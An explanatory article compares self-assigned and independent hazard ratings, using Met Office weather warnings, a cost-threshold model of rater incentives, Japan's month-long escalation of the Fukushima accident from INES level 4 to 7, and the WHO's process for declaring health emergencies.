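# Self-assigned and independently assigned hazard ratings

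## What a hazard rating is and who can set it

A hazard rating is a number or named level on a published scale of how dangerous an event, object or product is. Such scales include the seven-level scale on which Japan rated the 2011 Fukushima nuclear accident, the Torino scale for asteroids that might strike the Earth, and the capability levels that AI developers give their own models. People who never look at the underlying measurements use the level to decide whether to leave home or keep using a product. Some levels also trigger duties, restrictions or expenses.

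A self-assigned rating comes from the party that owns, operates, sells or is answerable for the hazard. An independently assigned rating comes from a body that doesn't own the hazard and wouldn't be worse off if the rating were high. Many arrangements fall between the two. Who sets the rating can affect how soon a high level is assigned and whether people believe it.

### From evidence to a level

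The Met Office, Britain's weather service, warns of severe weather in four colours: green, yellow, amber and red. *On the use of Bayesian decision theory for issuing natural hazard warnings* (Economou, Stephenson and colleagues, 2016) describes a software tool that gives the Met Office's forecasters a first guess at the colour. The tool takes 51 forecasts for the same place and time and counts how many fall into each of four bands of rainfall, which stand in for the harm the rain would do. An unpublished earlier draft, *A decision theoretic approach for issuing natural hazard warnings* (Economou, Stephenson and colleagues), gives the tool's full rule, under which any share above 60 per cent in the top band gives red. For midnight on 28 October 2013 in Devon, 35 of the 51 forecasts (69 per cent) were in the top band, above 30 millimetres, and more than 30 millimetres fell.

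A reader cannot work out the 35 forecasts from a red rating. An amber rating loses even more information, because the tool gives amber both when the chance of the heaviest rain is just over 20 per cent and when it is 60 per cent. Human forecasters then use their judgement to adjust the tool's first guess, and outsiders cannot easily reconstruct that judgement.

Because a hazard rating reduces detailed information to a few levels, somebody has to choose the thresholds. A threshold is the amount of evidence, probability or capability at which the next level applies, and meteorology alone can't determine where it should lie. Economou and colleagues demonstrated this by keeping the evidence fixed and comparing two hypothetical tables of losses, one for an ordinary user of warnings and one for a forecaster who fears embarrassment. A red warning followed by very little rain counts as a loss of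 25 points for the user and 70 for the forecaster. For each possible forecast, they then worked out which warning colour gave the lowest average loss.

| Most common forecast (mm of rain) | Colour under the user's costs | Colour under the forecaster's costs |
|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | green | green |
| 5–10 | yellow | green |
| 10–15 | yellow | green |
| 15–18 | amber | yellow |
| 18–20 | amber | amber |
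| 20–25 | red | amber |
| 25–30 | red | amber |
| over 30 | red | amber |

Under the forecaster's costs, red never appears. In the earlier draft, which used a slightly different table for the user, the chance of a miss, meaning heavy rain after only a green or yellow warning, was 3 per cent under the user's costs and 25 per cent under the forecaster's. The researchers made up both tables and had two winters of data from one county, so the result shows how forecasters could come to shade their warnings but doesn't prove that real ones do. The researchers say only that a forecaster "may hedge". Still, the Met Office tool's own rule behaved much like their imaginary forecaster, giving only one red warning in the winter of 2013–14.

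### Five roles

People tend to use the word "independent" without distinguishing five roles: holding the evidence, setting the level, appointing and paying the rater, bearing the consequences of a high level, and being able to contest it. Suppose a dam has a crack. The owner holds the evidence, because the owner's gauges record how fast the crack is growing. A consulting engineer, whom the owner chose and pays, sets the level. If she sets a high level, both the owner and the farmers downstream bear the consequences, because the owner has to lower the reservoir and lose electricity sales, and the farmers have to move their animals. A state inspector can contest the level if the law gives him access to the gauges.

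The owner holds the evidence, controls the engineer's appointment and stands to lose from a high hazard level, yet could truthfully advertise her rating as an outside one. If the state appointed and paid her instead, she would no longer have to please the owner to get her next contract, but she would still see only the readings that the owner passed on. Direct access to the gauges would fix that, but the farmers would still have no way to challenge her. Each change makes the rating somewhat more independent, so independence is a matter of degree. Access to the evidence probably deserves the most attention, since neither a rater nor a challenger can act on readings they haven't seen.

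ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), an international vocabulary for testing and certification, classifies assessments by who carries them out. A first-party assessment is done by the provider of the thing assessed, or by the person or organisation under assessment. A second-party assessment is done by somebody with a user's interest in the thing assessed, and a third-party assessment by somebody who is independent of the provider and has no user's interest. An outside consultant who works on the provider's behalf and under its control still counts as first-party. A regulator protecting consumers can count as second-party, because it represents users. The vocabulary also distinguishes independence, which is freedom from another's control or authority, from impartiality, which is objectivity about the outcome. An assessor can have one without the other, as when an employee is impartial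 or an independent body is biased.

The standard for inspection bodies, ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2026), sorts them into type A and type non-A by "the level of their independence" and applies the same impartiality rules to both. NATA's *ISO/IEC 17020:2026 Gap Analysis* (2026), a guide from Australia's National Association of Testing Authorities, sets out the tests for type A. The body may not design, make, supply, own, use or maintain the items it inspects, or competing ones. It may not share owners, board appointees or senior management with a company that does any of these things, unless the link cannot affect the result. It also may not have a contract that gives such a company control over the inspectors. A body that fails these tests can still inspect as type non-A if it keeps inspection separate from its other work. In such a body, the person who made or maintained an item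 normally may not inspect it.

Inspectors' pay must not influence their results, but a fee from the inspected company is not in itself on the list of disqualifying links. The list's final clause is broad enough, though, to cover a fee that gives the company power over the outcome. People with no part in the matter must decide or approve the response to a complaint, unless an alternative arrangement protects impartiality.

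These tests are mostly about control and do not directly cover who loses money or reputation when the level is high. A body that nobody controls can still lose a great deal, such as a government that would have to pay for an evacuation.

### What a high level costs the rater

A small model shows how such losses can change a rating. It is only an illustration, because raters seldom put figures on their own losses. Economou and colleagues class many warning systems in use as "heuristic", meaning that nobody has openly derived them from stated probabilities and losses.

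Let p be the probability, on the evidence so far, that the hazard is real. Let M be the rater's cost of missing it, and A the rater's cost of a false alarm, which is a high rating after which the feared event does not happen. Keeping quiet has an expected cost of pM. Announcing a high level has an expected cost of (1 − p)A. Announcing is cheaper when (1 − p)A is less than pM, which rearranges to:

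p > A / (A + M)

With M = 90 and A = 10, the rater announces once p passes 0.10. Weather forecasters use the same rule in a slightly different form. Palmer and Richardson, in *Decisions, decisions…!*, take a precaution that costs one tenth of the loss from unprepared-for bad weather, and conclude that the user should act when the probability exceeds 0.1. (If the loss is 100 and the precaution costs 10, a miss leaves the user 90 worse off than acting would have, hence M = 90.)

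Now add attached obligations that cost the rater K whenever it announces a high level, whether or not the hazard turns out to be real. The expected cost of announcing becomes (1 − p)A + K, and the rule becomes:

p > (A + K) / (A + M)

With K = 20 the threshold rises from 0.10 to 0.30. That rise may be justified, because shutdowns and evacuations cost money and anyone adding up everyone's costs would count them too. It becomes a distortion when the rater bears the costs in different proportions from everyone else. A rater who bears a third of every cost still announces at 0.30, because the thirds cancel. A rater who bears the full cost of false alarms and obligations but only a third of the cost of a miss, so that M = 30, waits until 0.75. If K grows as large as M, the threshold reaches 1 and the rater never announces.

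An official can also set a rating too high. If people blame the official only for misses, and others pay for the obligations, then A and K are both zero for that official. The threshold is then zero, so the faintest evidence is enough for a high level.

When evidence builds up gradually, a higher threshold means a later announcement. Suppose the probability that the hazard is real starts at 1 per cent, and each day's evidence doubles the odds.

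| Rater | A | K | M | Threshold | Day of announcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blamed only for misses | 0 | 0 | 90 | 0 | 0 |
| No obligations | 10 | 0 | 90 | 0.10 | 4 |
| Obligations of 20 | 10 | 20 | 90 | 0.30 | 6 |
| Obligations of 20, a third of the cost of a miss | 10 | 20 | 30 | 0.75 | 9 |

The slowest rater here is five days behind the one without obligations, though nobody has lied or misread the data. This kind of delay occurs when evidence of a hazard accumulates slowly. If the evidence all arrived in one day, as with an explosion in plain view, the three raters with thresholds above zero would announce together.

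Earthquake alarms show the same effect on a scale of seconds. *The limits of earthquake early warning* (Minson, Meier and colleagues, 2018) found that users who ask for alerts at lower levels of shaking get longer warnings on average, because a system cannot predict strong shaking until the earthquake has grown very large, unless the earthquake is very close to the user. Waiting for that growth uses up time in which people could take cover.

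Lowering the alert threshold means fewer damaging earthquakes are missed, but a larger share of alerts are false. *The Limits of Earthquake Early Warning Accuracy and Best Alerting Strategy* (Minson, Baltay and colleagues, 2019) measures this trade-off by simulating ten million earthquakes and an ideal alarm that receives each one's size and location immediately, so that the only uncertainty is how hard the ground will shake at the user's location. For a user who suffers damage when the ground's acceleration passes 20 per cent of gravity, alerting when the probability of damaging shaking reaches 0.5 misses 72 per cent of damaging earthquakes, and 31 per cent of alerts are false. A threshold of 0.9 misses 98 per cent, and 6 per cent of alerts are false. A threshold of 0.1 misses 27 per cent, and 70 per cent of alerts are false.

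The best threshold depends on the user. Where damage would be a hundred times as bad as taking the precaution, as with ducking under a desk, alerting at 0.05 removes 80 per cent of the preventable loss, even though 79 per cent of the alerts are false. Alerting at 0.5 removes 28 per cent. An emergency shutdown of a nuclear power plant, however, costs more than $250 million, so shutting down at every weak signal would soon become too expensive. No single threshold suits both kinds of user, but a single public level has to serve them both.

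A high threshold alone is also weak evidence of self-interest. *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited* (Roulston and Smith, 2004) changes the standard model so that people obey warnings less often as false alarms become more common. In this version, a forecaster who cares only about the public's interest can do better by waiting for a higher probability than the ratio of costs would suggest. The gain is largest when users are moderately intolerant of false alarms and highly confident forecasts are fairly common. Roulston and Smith prefer to publish the probability itself so that forecasters forecast and users decide, whereas a rating scale does not keep those roles separate.

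### Judging a rating afterwards

One standard for judging a rating is whether the rater raised the level when the evidence then available supported it. The eventual outcome is a poor guide to this. In the first version of the model, a rater who announces at exactly p = 0.10 will see nothing happen nine times out of ten, but will have been right to announce every time. A downgrade, which is a later public lowering of the level, therefore does not show that the earlier level was wrong. The earlier level was wrong if the evidence at the time did not support it. If the evidence did support it and new evidence then pointed the other way, both changes were correct. This matters most for a provisional rating, which a rater publishes while the facts are incomplete and expects to revise.

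Under-rating a hazard means giving it a lower level than the evidence available at the time supports. It can go unnoticed when no disaster follows. A dam owner who keeps quiet about a crack with a 0.6 probability of causing disaster has under-rated it, even if the dam holds. To establish under-rating, an investigator needs a dated record of who knew what. If the owner withheld gauge readings from the engineer, her low rating may have been reasonable given what she had, and the fault is the owner's.

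The other standard is credibility, which covers both accuracy and public belief. Accuracy is judged over many ratings. When a forecaster gives a 10 per cent chance, the event should follow about one time in ten. Economou and colleagues ran this check on the raw forecast counts behind the Met Office tool and found that the counts overstated the chance of the heaviest rain. How people respond to warnings depends heavily on whether they believe them. Even an accurate rater who announces early will issue many downgrades, and may suffer a cry-wolf effect, in which people stop believing or heeding warnings because earlier ones came to nothing. Conversely, a rater who habitually sets levels too low can keep the public's trust for years if the hazard is rare.

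## How Japan rated the Fukushima nuclear accident

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami knocked out the power supply at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in north-eastern Japan, and three of its reactors lost their cooling. Within a day of the first explosion, Japan's nuclear regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), rated the accident level 4 on the international scale. It raised the rating to 5 on 18 March and to 7, the highest level, on 12 April. Only the 1986 Chernobyl accident had reached level 7 before. NISA was part of the ministry that promoted nuclear power, so the month's delay in assigning the top level raised suspicions that officials were playing the accident down. Their defenders replied that nobody had been able to measure the radioactive release sooner.

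### The scale and its three criteria

In 1990 the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency brought experts together to draw up the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES). The scale's user manual, the IAEA's *INES* (2009), classes events with no safety significance as level 0, incidents as levels 1 to 3, and accidents as levels 4 to 7. The designers intended each level to be about ten times as severe as the one below it.

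A rater judges each event by three criteria and uses whichever gives the highest level. The first is the effect on people and the environment, measured by the doses people received or, in large accidents, by the amount of radioactive material that escaped. The second is damage to the barriers and controls inside the plant, such as melted fuel. The third is "defence in depth", the layers of safety equipment and procedures that should stop a fault from becoming an accident. If several layers fail, this criterion can give a level as high as 3 even if no radioactive material escapes and nobody is harmed.

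| Level | Name | Release to the air (terabecquerels of iodine-131 or equivalent) | Damage to a power reactor's fuel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | accident with local consequences | tens to about 500 | more than about 0.1% of the core's radioactive material escapes from the fuel |
| 5 | accident with wider consequences | about 500 to 5,000 | more than a few per cent of the fuel melts |
| 6 | serious accident | about 5,000 to 50,000 | cannot give this level |
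| 7 | major accident | more than about 50,000 | cannot give this level |

A becquerel is one radioactive decay per second, and a terabecquerel is a trillion becquerels. A damaged reactor releases a mixture of substances, so the rater multiplies the amount of each by a factor that reflects the dose it would give people, and adds the results. The factor is 1 for iodine-131, 20 for strontium-90, 40 for caesium-137 and zero for gases such as xenon. A release of 100 terabecquerels of iodine-131 and 10 of caesium-137 therefore counts as 500 terabecquerels, on the boundary between levels 4 and 5.

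The IAEA based the upper levels on the amount of radioactive material released, because ratings based on doses alone would make a severe accident look minor if a prompt evacuation kept doses low.

An accident can melt a reactor's fuel on a large scale and still be rated no higher than level 5. In one of the manual's worked examples, which closely resembles the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, more than a tenth of the fuel melts but the containment holds, and the event is rated level 5. A rater who knows that fuel has melted, but not how much radioactive material has escaped, can justify level 5 and nothing higher, and Japan's regulator was in roughly that position for weeks.

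An INES level is not supposed to trigger any duty. The IAEA's later guide, *The Use of the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES)* (2014), says countries should not use ratings to decide on emergency action, because an event is rated only once enough is known about it, and an evacuation has to start earlier. In terms of the expected-cost rule, the scale's designers set the cost of attached obligations at zero. A high level can still embarrass an operator or a government, and some operators have added a further cost by counting INES ratings in performance schemes. The IAEA warns that such schemes create pressure to justify a lower level. It adds that raters can waste a lot of time arguing over whether an event deserves level 0 or level 1, when the public should be told that the difference hardly matters.

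### Who sets the level

Although the scale is international, each country rates the events on its own territory, and the IAEA circulates the ratings. On 12 April 2011 Japan told the IAEA in advance that it was about to announce level 7, and then formally submitted the rating, according to an IAEA notice reproduced in beSpacific's *Fukushima Nuclear Accident Update*. An IAEA committee reviews the ratings and can advise a country that it has made a mistake, but the country makes the final decision.

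The IAEA also lets each country choose who rates its events. Its 2014 guide describes the choice as a compromise between knowledge and trust, because the plant's operator may understand an event best but be the least trusted party while it is happening. Under the guide's good practices, the operator proposes a level, using staff who don't run the plant, and the regulator agrees to every rating, even levels 0 and 1. The IAEA expects both sides to act out of self-interest when they negotiate. The operator may press for a level that is too low, and the regulator for one higher than the facts justify.

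The Office for Nuclear Regulation's *The Role of the UK International Nuclear & Radiological Event Scale (INES)* (2021) describes Britain's procedure, which follows this pattern. If a safety system fails at a British power station, the company that holds the licence rates the event and includes the level in its report to the Office for Nuclear Regulation, the national regulator. A national officer then reviews the level. This officer is one of the regulator's inspectors but does the INES work separately from the regulator's ordinary duties.

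If the justification looks weak, the officer writes to the company for more evidence and asks for a reply within two weeks. The officer then rates the event independently from the IAEA manual, with help from the regulator's specialists. If the two levels differ, the officer discusses the difference with the company, tells it which level will be recorded, and gives it seven days to object. The officer can impose a level, but only as a last resort, after consulting the company and the chief nuclear inspector and notifying the government department responsible for energy.

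For an event at level 2 or above, the officer writes a plain-English description from the company's information, the department checks the facts, and the officer posts the rating on the IAEA's system. The Office for Nuclear Regulation expects preliminary details to appear there within 24 hours of the operator's report.

The British company therefore proposes the first level, and an officer it did not appoint makes the final decision. The officer's independence is limited because most of the evidence comes from the company. The officer can check ratings by occasionally sampling reports, so a low rating that nobody questions may stand. The department that checks the text also has an interest in the nuclear industry, though its formal task is only to review the facts.

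Operators have a smaller role in the United States. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) does not require plant owners to classify events on INES, and its own staff rate them instead. Under the NRC's *International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES) Participation* (2026), the office in charge usually has 48 hours to propose a level after staff decide that they can share the report. If it needs longer to estimate the consequences, it gives a provisional rating.

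In 2011, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) ran the plant and held its readings, while NISA set the accident's severity level. Kyodo News' *Japan ups Fukushima nuke crisis severity to 7, same as Chernobyl* (2011) describes NISA as an agency under the industry ministry. NISA did not own the reactors, so its rating was not self-assigned in the way a rating from TEPCO would have been. But a top rating would reflect badly on the ministry's nuclear policy and on NISA's own supervision of the plant, so NISA was not fully independent either. The Nuclear Safety Commission, a separate government panel, could make its own estimate of the release, which became important in April.

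### From level 4 to level 7

The earthquake cut the outside power lines, the tsunami flooded the diesel generators, and the backup batteries ran down within hours, so the plant's instruments failed. The IAEA later reconstructed what a careful rater could have concluded in the first few days. The loss of cooling alone justified level 3. The state of the fuel was uncertain, so the damage criterion allowed any level from 0 to 5. There was no figure for the release, so the environmental criterion allowed any level from 0 to 7. Overall, the accident belonged between level 3 and level 7.

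Japan announced level 4 for unit 1, the first reactor to explode. *Was Fukushima Rated Correctly on INES?* (Merrifield, 2011) dates the announcement to 13 March, the day after the hydrogen explosion at the unit. Merrifield, a former NRC commissioner then working for a company with nuclear business, wrote the article for the American Nuclear Society's website. Level 4 was within the range that the evidence allowed, but near the bottom. The IAEA's 2014 guide recommends level 5 over level 4 when a rater is reasonably confident that cooling has failed across the core, because most of the fuel will then probably melt. By that advice, the first rating from NISA, Japan's nuclear regulator, was a level too low, though the IAEA didn't publish the guide until three years later.

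On 14 March, after an explosion at unit 3, the French nuclear regulator was already arguing for a higher rating of level 5 or 6, as Merrifield records. It had no better instruments at the plant than the Japanese did, and was judging what three uncooled reactors and two explosions probably meant.

On 18 March NISA provisionally gave level 5 to units 1, 2 and 3 separately, and level 3 to unit 4, where a pool of used fuel had lost its cooling. Dalton (2011) reported in *Fukushima-Daiichi Events Provisionally Rated INES Level 5* that NISA raised unit 1 from a provisional level 4 because workers had vented gas from the reactors' containment vessels to relieve the pressure, and the dose rate at the edge of the site had passed the limit of 0.5 millisieverts an hour. NISA also told the IAEA that failed equipment had made some measurements impossible.

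Albright and Walrond, two analysts at the Institute for Science and International Security (ISIS), an American research group, disagreed and argued for level 6 in *Characterizing the Crisis at Fukushima Daiichi Nuclear Power Station*. They pointed to the explosions, the contamination of land and sea, and the widening evacuation zone. The release might also have been worse than anyone thought, they argued, because the monitors that should have recorded its first days were broken or too few. The evacuation zone is weak evidence because, under the INES rules, raters must ignore protective measures, which governments may order as a precaution. ISIS also had no estimate of the total release, so it could not have shown that the accident met the definition of level 6.

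On 12 April, NISA put the release to the air at 370,000 terabecquerels of iodine-131 equivalent. A NISA official told foreign journalists that the Japan Nuclear Energy Safety Organization, a public technical body, had carried out the work, according to the transcript in Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Press briefing at the Prime Minister's Office for members of the foreign press* (2011). *Fukushima-Daiichi INES Rating Increased To Level 7* (Dalton, 2011) lists the components as 130,000 terabecquerels of iodine-131 and 6,100 of caesium-137. With the manual's factor of 40, the caesium counts as 244,000, for a total of about 374,000. Caesium therefore accounts for nearly two thirds of the total, although far less of it escaped.

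The Nuclear Safety Commission estimated the release at 630,000 terabecquerels. Level 7 starts at about 50,000, so NISA's figure was more than seven times the threshold and the Commission's more than twelve times. Both estimates therefore supported a level 7 rating, despite the large difference between them.

Many people took the new level to mean that the plant was getting worse. The Atomic Energy Society of Japan tried to correct this in *Comments on INES level 7 tentative estimation for Fukushima-Daiichi Accident*, explaining that conditions at the plant had not changed in those days and that radiation around it was gradually falling. Merrifield thought the late announcement had added to fears that the accident was worsening. NISA had to explain why the upgrade did not mean there had been a new disaster.

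Level 7 also put Fukushima beside Chernobyl, and Merrifield suggested that the new rating might be too high because Chernobyl had released about ten times as much radioactive material, had spread it much further, and had exposed people whom the authorities were slow to evacuate. The manual's worked example of a Chernobyl-like accident totals 5.4 million terabecquerels, and NISA's estimate for Fukushima was about 7 per cent of that. INES has no level above 7, but if its tenfold steps continued, level 8 would start at 500,000 terabecquerels and level 9 at 5 million. The two accidents would then be one or two levels apart, depending on which Japanese estimate was used. Since NISA's estimate of 370,000 terabecquerels is well above the published threshold for level 7, Merrifield's complaint is really about the top of the scale.

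### Three reactors, one accident

Before 12 April the Japanese authorities rated parts of the disaster separately. World Nuclear News' *Fukushima moved to Level 7* (2011) counts eight INES ratings across Fukushima Daiichi and its sister plant, Fukushima Daiini. Albright and Walrond objected at the time. They wrote that the radioactive material was a collective hazard, although it came from several buildings, and that NISA should judge the accident as a whole. The level 7 rating treated units 1, 2 and 3 as a single event, but unit 4 kept its separate level 3 rating.

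Rating each reactor separately can produce a lower level than rating their combined release. For example, if three reactors each released 20,000 terabecquerels, a regulator rating them separately would assign each one level 6, and the public would never hear of a level 7 accident. The combined release would be 60,000 terabecquerels, which is level 7. People downwind would breathe the combined release, so the separate ratings would understate what they were exposed to.

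The effect must have been less direct at Fukushima. If three reactors released 370,000 terabecquerels in total, at least one must have released 123,000 or more, which is over twice the level 7 threshold. A regulator who knew the total could not have kept all three reactors at level 5, even with separate ratings.

Separate ratings probably mattered because they drew attention to the damage inside each reactor. Air and soil samples can show how much radioactive material has escaped from a whole site, but they don't readily show which of three neighbouring buildings it came from. A regulator who rates each building separately therefore tends to rely on the state of its fuel, and that criterion cannot give more than level 5. Rating the site as a whole requires estimating the total release, which eventually led to the level 7 rating.

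### Was the delay deliberate?

NISA and the Nuclear Safety Commission said at a joint press conference that most of the radioactive material had escaped within a few days of 11 March (World Socialist Web Site, 2011). Half of NISA's total would be 185,000 terabecquerels, so the accident had very probably passed the threshold for level 7 by the time NISA announced level 5 on 18 March. A preliminary calculation by the Commission put the peak rate at up to 10,000 terabecquerels an hour, according to a news report reposted by the blog Desdemona Despair. At that rate, a release would reach 50,000 terabecquerels in five hours.

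Level 5 was therefore wrong in hindsight, but that doesn't settle whether NISA under-rated the accident on the evidence it had in March.

Denis Flory, a senior IAEA official, defended the Japanese authorities on the day of the upgrade. He told journalists that Japan had raised the level once it could assess the total release, and that the authorities "didn't wait for the scale (to change) to take full measures", Fox News reported.

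The evidence for the second claim is good. Merrifield notes that before 1 April the authorities had already evacuated people within 20 kilometres of the plant and stopped the consumption of contaminated milk and spinach. An IAEA update records that on 11 April, the day before the upgrade, the government announced further evacuation areas beyond 20 kilometres. Officials therefore did not wait for the level 7 rating before moving people. The low rating probably did little harm to people near the plant, whose safety depended on evacuation orders. It was more misleading for people elsewhere who knew only the number, and who for 25 days saw Fukushima rated the same as Three Mile Island.

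The measurement claim is partly convincing. NISA had lost many of its instruments, and nobody can directly measure how much material has left a reactor's fuel. But choosing between levels 5, 6 and 7 needs only a rough estimate, because the thresholds are a factor of ten apart. An estimate seven times too low would still have put Fukushima at level 7. Under the manual, in force since before the accident, raters who cannot determine the release accurately are to make an initial estimate and give a provisional level. The IAEA also describes models that estimate a release from air and soil samples, and notes that these data are usually available soon afterwards.

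NISA also had the simpler option of saying in March that the accident was "at least level 5". This was true on the evidence about the fuel, and the public would have known that the rating might rise. Calling a rating provisional is less informative because it doesn't tell people whether to expect a rise or a fall.

Merrifield thought the higher level was due "a week or two sooner", which would have been between 29 March and 5 April. He gives no calculation. He relies on the events up to 12 April, including the airborne releases, the evacuation and food controls, and contaminated water seen flowing into the sea on 2 April. The INES rules exclude protective measures such as evacuation and food controls, and the other events don't establish the total release. In the same article he doubts that the accident deserved level 7 at all. His estimate is best read as an experienced former regulator's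 opinion that NISA was slow. The Commission's account of an early release suggests that the true delay may have been longer.

None of this shows that anyone held the number back on purpose. Proof would require a dated estimate above the level 6 or 7 threshold that officials had seen and withheld, and neither Merrifield nor Albright and Walrond offer one. NISA's place in the industry ministry gave it a motive to prefer a low number, but a regulator without that motive might also have waited for firm figures in the middle of a disaster. The motive could also have delayed the rating without dishonesty, if it led officials to want more evidence before they announced the top level.

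The Nuclear Safety Commission may have helped prompt NISA to raise the level on 12 April, the day after the Commission released its preliminary calculation. The two bodies presented their totals together, so they may have planned the timing jointly, but NISA would have found level 5 very hard to defend once a second public body had published figures that large. Weeks earlier, the outsiders in France and at ISIS had given ratings closer than NISA's to the eventual level, but they had no figures of their own to support those ratings.

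### New guidance and a new regulator

The IAEA built several lessons from Fukushima into its 2014 guide. When one outside cause, such as an earthquake, makes several reactors on a site release material, the country should now add the releases together and give one rating under the release criterion. Albright and Walrond had called for this method. The country should still rate damage that stays inside the site separately for each reactor. While the facts are unclear, it can announce a range of levels or use the words "at least".

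The guide also covers how revisions damage trust. The IAEA considers it equally harmful to raise a low provisional rating and to reduce a high one, and it thinks frequent changes suggest that nobody understands the accident or has it under control. It therefore wants a provisional rating to be the best available judgement of the final outcome, and advises countries to consider how likely a later change is before announcing a rating. The advice is sensible, but it could also encourage a nervous regulator to say nothing. The IAEA tries to prevent that by asking for a rating, or a range, as soon as there is enough information for one.

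The IAEA's request that other countries refrain from "second guessing" a rating is more questionable. The IAEA argues that only the organisations managing an accident have the detailed information needed to rate it. That is often true, but at Fukushima the French regulator's early judgement was better than NISA's. If foreign regulators keep quiet, the public loses some of the few assessments by people with technical knowledge and no responsibility for the plant.

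The basic rules underlying this guidance have changed little. Under the NRC's directive of January 2026, staff must still rate events by the 2008 edition of the manual, which was in force when the tsunami struck.

In 2012 Japan also replaced its regulator, NISA, with the Nuclear Regulation Authority, which sits outside the industry ministry. The Authority's best-known INES decision came in August 2013, when TEPCO found that a tank at Fukushima Daiichi was leaking highly radioactive water. The Authority first rated the leak level 1. As TEPCO raised its estimate of the leak to about 300 tonnes, the Authority proposed level 3, consulted the IAEA, and confirmed the new rating before the end of the month.

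Level 1 covers a weakness in safety arrangements, with no serious consequences. Under the criterion for barriers and controls, level 3 requires a few thousand terabecquerels of radioactive material to reach a part of the site that was not designed to hold it. The rating depends as much on the substances in the water as on its volume, because the IAEA manual treats one terabecquerel of spilled strontium-90 as equivalent to 140 of molybdenum-99, its reference substance for liquid spills. A regulator who has not yet seen both the volume and the laboratory results can easily misrate a spill by two levels.

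The Authority moved from its first rating to its last in days, whereas NISA took a month. The Authority's independence may not explain the difference, because the leak was much easier to rate. Workers can measure the water level in a tank and send a sample to a laboratory, but nobody could do the equivalent for three wrecked reactors. The Authority also consulted the IAEA, which gave it an outside opinion on how to read the rules and may have made the result more credible, but the decision stayed in Japan. The Office for Nuclear Regulation tells its own national officer that such consultation can take a long time and helps more with points of principle than with particular events.

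### Missing and uneven ratings

Fukushima was so large that Japan had to rate it, but participation in INES is voluntary and most smaller events never enter the international record. Countries have generally agreed to report events at level 2 and above, along with any that attract international attention. Britain's national officer normally takes no further action on events at levels 0 and 1. The NRC rarely reports such events to the IAEA, and only after its commissioners have had three working days to review them.

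The scale also doesn't cover wrong doses given to patients during treatment, military accidents or deliberate attacks. Britain will not post an event involving a lost radioactive source unless all the interested parties agree, whatever level the officer has given it. When many similar reactors share a fault, one country may issue a single notice for all of them, while another may issue one for each site.

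Countries can also rate similar events differently. The IAEA accepts that it is difficult to be precisely consistent at the boundary between levels 0 and 1, where most disputes arise, and says in its 2014 guide that the choice there is sometimes subjective. A country whose operators propose the ratings and whose regulator checks only a sample may record fewer level 1 events than a country whose regulator rates every event, even if their plants are equally safe.

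For these reasons the IAEA tells people not to use INES to compare the safety of plants, companies or countries. The same gaps make it hard to find out whether self-interested raters choose lower levels. A country may report few events because its plants are excellent or because it is reluctant to report, and the count alone doesn't show which. To test for bias, someone independent would have to rate a set of events from the original plant records, including events at level 0 and those that nobody rated.

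## How the WHO declares a health emergency

Japan rated its own nuclear accident at Fukushima, and the IAEA passed the rating on. For disease outbreaks, governments have given the final decision to the Director-General of the World Health Organization (WHO), the United Nations' health agency. The Director-General decides whether an outbreak is a "public health emergency of international concern" (PHEIC), even if the affected country disagrees.

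WHO made eight such declarations between 2009 and 2024. It made the ninth on 17 May 2026, over Ebola in the Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC) and Uganda, two days after a laboratory identified the virus. During the previous large Ebola epidemic in the same part of the DRC, WHO took almost a year to declare an emergency.

### A national report and an international decision

WHO declares health emergencies under the International Health Regulations, a binding agreement among 197 states that took its modern form in 2005. Under Annex 2, a government asks four questions about an outbreak on its territory: whether the effect on public health is serious, whether the event is unusual or unexpected, and whether there is a significant risk that it will spread abroad or that other countries will restrict travel or trade, with these two risks counted separately. If the answer to any two is yes,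 the government must notify WHO. Governments must report even a single case of a few diseases, including smallpox and SARS, and must always assess Ebola using the four questions.

WHO's member states revised the Regulations in the World Health Assembly's *Strengthening preparedness for and response to public health emergencies through targeted amendments* (2024). Under the revised text, a government must notify WHO within 24 hours of assessing the information, so a slow assessment can delay notification by weeks without breaking the deadline.

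WHO may also learn of an outbreak from other sources, such as news reports or foreign laboratories. Before acting on such a report, it has to ask the government concerned to verify it, and the government has 24 hours to send a first reply. If the government turns down WHO's offer to help assess the outbreak, WHO "should" tell other countries what it knows when the danger is great enough. The European Commission's *Annex to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2024) prints this wording alongside the old version, which used "may".

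The Director-General then decides whether the event is a PHEIC. It must be extraordinary, endanger other states through the international spread of disease, and be one that may need a coordinated international response. Unlike the nuclear scale, which has thresholds in terabecquerels, the definition contains no numbers, so the case count alone doesn't determine whether an event qualifies.

An Emergency Committee of outside experts normally advises on the decision. The Director-General chooses its members from a standing list, and at least one should be an expert nominated by the affected country. That country's government can also present its views to the committee. The Director-General must consider the committee's advice, information from the country, the Annex 2 questions, the science, and the risks to health and international traffic, but does not have to follow the committee's advice.

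Before declaring an emergency, the Director-General consults the affected country, which can delay the declaration but cannot veto it. If the two agree that there is an emergency, the Director-General asks the committee what countries should do about it. If they cannot agree within 48 hours, the question of whether there is an emergency goes through the committee procedure.

A declaration allows WHO to issue "temporary recommendations" on matters such as screening travellers. These are not binding and expire after three months unless WHO renews them, so a committee usually meets about every three months while an emergency lasts.

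Until recently there was a single level, and an outbreak either was a PHEIC or was not. The 2024 amendments added a higher one, the "pandemic emergency", which has been in force since 19 September 2025, the date in WHO's *Amended International Health Regulations enter into force* (2025). It applies to a PHEIC caused by a communicable disease that meets four further conditions:

- it has spread widely to and within several countries, or is at high risk of doing so;
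- it exceeds the capacity of their health systems, or is at high risk of doing so;
- it causes substantial social or economic disruption, or is at high risk of doing so;
- it needs rapid, equitable and better-coordinated international action that involves the whole of government and society.

In January 2020, some members of WHO's COVID-19 committee thought it too early for a PHEIC, objected to the all-or-nothing choice, and wanted an intermediate level of alert. In later negotiations, member states rejected a proposed "early action alert" below the PHEIC and instead added a level above it, the pandemic emergency. A Director-General who is worried but unsure still has no formal level to use. Eleven states, including the United States and Germany, rejected the 2024 amendments, several of them only until their parliaments approve, so the legal effect of a pandemic emergency in those states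 is uncertain.

### Why a government might report late

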